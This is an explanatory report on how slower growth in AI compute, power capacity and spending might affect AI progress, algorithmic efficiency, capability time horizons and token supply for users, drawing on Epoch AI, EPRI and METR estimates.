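In an essay on lead times, Epoch AI expects longer building times to delay OpenAI's growth to $1 trillion of compute by about five years. The delays accumulate as investors wait for each step to pay off. Adding one year for each tenfold increase in compute would give a delay of only about two years, because OpenAI had about $15 billion of compute in 2025 and was less than two tenfold increases from $1 trillion.

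Events since the essay came out don't show this slowdown yet. The essay assumed that OpenAI's spending on compute would grow 2.2-fold a year, but in November 2026 Epoch AI put the growth at threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. The essay also predicted that Meta's Hyperion campus would pass 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030, while Epoch AI now expects a large first phase to be running in early 2028. Investors also don't always wait for results, since lenders committed much of the money for Anthropic's data centers before its revenue took off. The argument could still prove right at a larger scale, where developers need new chip factories that take years to build.

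The leading developers have also grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's compute. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's compute grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 400,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. That is about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, so they had plenty of room to expand. The rest ran other companies' models, social media feeds, image generators and much else.

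Suppose the two companies start with 20% and keep growing fourfold a year while the world's total triples:

years until they use 80% = ln 4 ÷ ln (4 ÷ 3) ≈ 4.8

If the world's total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the year to November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic would get there in 3.2 years, or early 2029. They would probably have to slow down before then, because Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and need much of it themselves. After that, OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute could grow only about as fast as the world's supply.

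For the whole industry's computing power to quadruple each year, capital expenditure would have to roughly triple annually, because chips give about 30% more computing per dollar each year. Epoch AI expects capital expenditure to be around $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1% of world output. Tripling every year would take it to $27 trillion in 2030. Even at the recent growth rate of 70% a year, it would reach about $5 trillion in 2030 and $24 trillion in 2033, about a fifth of today's world output. Only an AI-driven economic boom could support spending on that scale, and lenders were already becoming more cautious in the autumn of 2026.

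Computing power would keep growing even if spending on chips stopped rising. Suppose the total has just grown 2.5-fold in a year, from 40 to 100 units. If developers spend the same amount the next year on chips that provide 30% more computing power per dollar, they add 78 units instead of 60, and the total grows 1.8-fold. If chips keep improving at that rate, the total grows 1.6-fold and then 1.5-fold in the following two years, ignoring retired chips. Annual growth then slows toward 1.3-fold, the rate at which chips improve.

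*Slowdown After 2028* makes a similar argument about frontier training. It calculates that the computing speed of the largest training systems increased about 160-fold in the four years to 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. After 2027–2029 it forecasts growth three to four times slower, which is about 1.4- to 1.5-fold a year. Repeating this decade's gain would then take 20 to 25 years.

### From 50 to 500 gigawatts

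Extending EPRI's forecast for the United States shows how soon the trend would run into the size of the economy. Going from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030 means growth of about 58% a year:

(50 ÷ 5)^(1/5) ≈ 1.58

Another five years at that rate would bring AI capacity to 500 GW in 2035. US power plants produced 477 GW on average in 2023, so AI data centers running at full capacity would need about as much electricity as the whole country uses today. At 70% of capacity, they would need almost three-quarters of it.

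Developers would have to add about 185 GW in 2035 alone. That is about three and a half times the generating capacity the United States added in 2025 but only a third of what China added, so building power plants at this rate is physically possible. But at $38 billion per gigawatt, the computing equipment and buildings would cost $7 trillion, about a fifth of US GDP. Better chips wouldn't lower this cost much, because computing per dollar and per watt have improved at similar rates, so the cost per gigawatt has stayed roughly constant.

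The starting figure of 5 GW now looks too low. If half of the 30 GW of chips sold by the end of 2025 were in the United States, the country had about 15 GW. If capacity grew 58% a year from there, it would reach 50 GW in 2028 and 500 GW in 2033. Tripling the starting point brings the problem forward by only about two years, so the conclusion depends little on which figure is right.

If AI's power capacity grew only 10% a year after 2030, better chips would still let compute grow about 1.5-fold a year.

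### Doing more with the same compute

Developers also keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates this gain at about threefold a year but notes that the data are consistent with anything from twofold to sixfold. Google DeepMind estimates that efficiency doubles every eight months, or grows 2.8-fold a year. EPRI reports that V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, matched Llama 3.1 405B on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute.

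Researchers multiply growth in training compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency to get growth in "effective compute". If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms make it three times as productive, effective compute grows twelvefold. If compute grew more slowly, algorithms might keep improving threefold a year, or their progress might slow too. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and some ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, so testing them takes a lot of compute. Ostrovsky's guide shows that final training runs take less than a quarter of research and development compute at the three developers with data. The table compares these two possibilities for algorithmic progress.

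| Yearly growth in compute | Effective compute if algorithms still improve threefold | Effective compute if algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 12-fold | 12-fold |
| 2-fold | 6-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 1.4-fold | 4.2-fold | 1.8-fold |

"In proportion" means that if compute takes twice as long to double, gains from algorithms also take twice as long. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concluded in an earlier study that better hardware and algorithms probably couldn't fully make up for slower growth in compute. The table supports this in both cases, but the loss is much smaller if algorithms keep improving independently of compute.

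Chip designers can also increase the useful work chips do by more than the usual measure of compute suggests. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute had grown 2.6-fold. Agents working through long tasks need fast memory and fast links between chips as well as raw computing speed, and Epoch AI's new performance index accounts for all three. The finding covers only one year, and designers may not keep improving memory and links this quickly.

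### What slower compute growth would do to progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower growth in computing power would affect what AI systems can do. They measured ability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert would take. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

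Their model has two parts. A time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve through experiments that themselves need compute. New ideas also get harder to find, so algorithms improve at a steady rate only if the compute for experiments keeps growing. Since time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that one is proportional to the other:

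future growth in time horizon = (past growth in time horizon ÷ past growth in compute) × future growth in compute

Growth here means the rate on a logarithmic scale. If compute starts taking twice as long to double, so will the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues then applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth in compute slows around 2028. AI systems would reach a time horizon of one month at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. The calendar dates are already outdated, because they start from 2025 models and budgets, and OpenAI was planning to triple its spending on compute in 2026.

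A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones because more of the progress toward them happens after it begins. Suppose the doubling time rises from seven months to fourteen after the next two doublings. A milestone four doublings away would arrive after 42 months instead of 28, a delay of just over a year. A milestone eight doublings away would take 98 months instead of 56, a delay of three and a half years.

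The evidence for the model is suggestive but limited. Whitfill and colleagues checked it on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but use the same algorithms. Time horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation. Adjusting for how efficiently each model had used its compute raised that share to 95%. But the gains leveled off somewhat in the largest models, and the check did not test the more doubtful assumption that progress in algorithms depends only on compute for experiments.

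If researchers' work matters too, slower compute growth does less damage. Whitfill and colleagues sketch this case in an appendix. As an example, assume that training compute and algorithms have contributed equally to past progress, and that compute and research labor contribute equally to finding algorithms. If compute growth halves but labor keeps growing at its old rate, equal to compute's:

progress, relative to before = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 63%

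If AI agents made the supply of research labor grow three times as fast, the same calculation would give 113%, meaning progress would speed up despite the slowdown in compute.

AI labs are using many more agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. Greater use doesn't mean an equal increase in research, and the agents take up compute that could otherwise go to experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Forethought calls a rough research note, still concludes that there is a good chance AI could keep improving its own algorithms at an accelerating pace without more hardware.

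The theoretical model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) helps explain the disagreement. In the model, AI progress feeds on itself if each improvement raises the productivity of later research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next improvement. In the basic version, more compute speeds up research without changing this balance, so a compute shortage would slow self-reinforcing progress but not stop it. But only part of each improvement may carry over into later research, and Burtsev allows that this part can shrink when experiments are short of computing capacity. A severe enough shortage could therefore stop AI progress from feeding on itself. Nobody has yet measured these quantities well enough to tell which case applies.

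### Shortages for users

AI users may notice a shortage of compute well before training slows. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips, about 40% of AI compute, could have produced at the end of 2025. It assumes that all the chips ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model, and adjusts its calculations to match 111 real tests. A token averages a little less than a word.

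| Type of request | Tokens read | Tokens written | Output of all the chips, per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion |
| Typical coding agent | 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion |
| Agent with a long history | 128,000 | 1,000 | 500 million |

Long requests reduce output so much because the chips must process all the earlier text and then reread a stored version of it for every new token.

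Epoch AI estimated that demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second and growing about tenfold a year. Supply grew 3.4-fold a year, so the ratio of demand to supply rises almost threefold a year. If demand was 1 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025, there were already too few chips for agents with long histories. There would be too few for typical coding agents in the second half of 2027 and for general use about a year later. Adding all the other AI chips in the world would delay each shortfall by less than a year.

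The demand figure is much less certain than the supply figure. It rests partly on how many tokens Google and other providers process, many of which may come from small, cheap models. Demand also grew while prices were falling, and would grow more slowly if they rose. Supply for agents may be growing faster than Epoch AI expected in May. If it keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, the ratio of demand to supply would rise about 2.2-fold a year instead of almost threefold.

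Rising prices and rationing already pointed to a shortage of computing power in 2026. By May, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since January. Anthropic had lowered its usage limits at busy times and agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, more than it had spent on compute in all of 2025.

If the largest models become more expensive, ordinary users could turn to smaller ones. The cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen at least ninefold a year, according to Epoch AI, so a small model can soon do what only a large one could before. The best models would go mainly to customers such as software companies, which earn enough from them to pay the higher prices.

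Strong customer demand could also slow training while total compute is still growing fast, because the same chips can train models and serve customers. For example, if a developer uses half its compute to serve customers, and its total doubles in a year but customers take three-quarters of the new total, the amount left for training and experiments doesn't grow at all. EPRI cites a theoretical argument against such a large shift, based on the idea that developers get the most from their compute by dividing it about equally between training and use. A better-trained model can often give an equally good answer with less compute, so training also helps a developer serve more customers.
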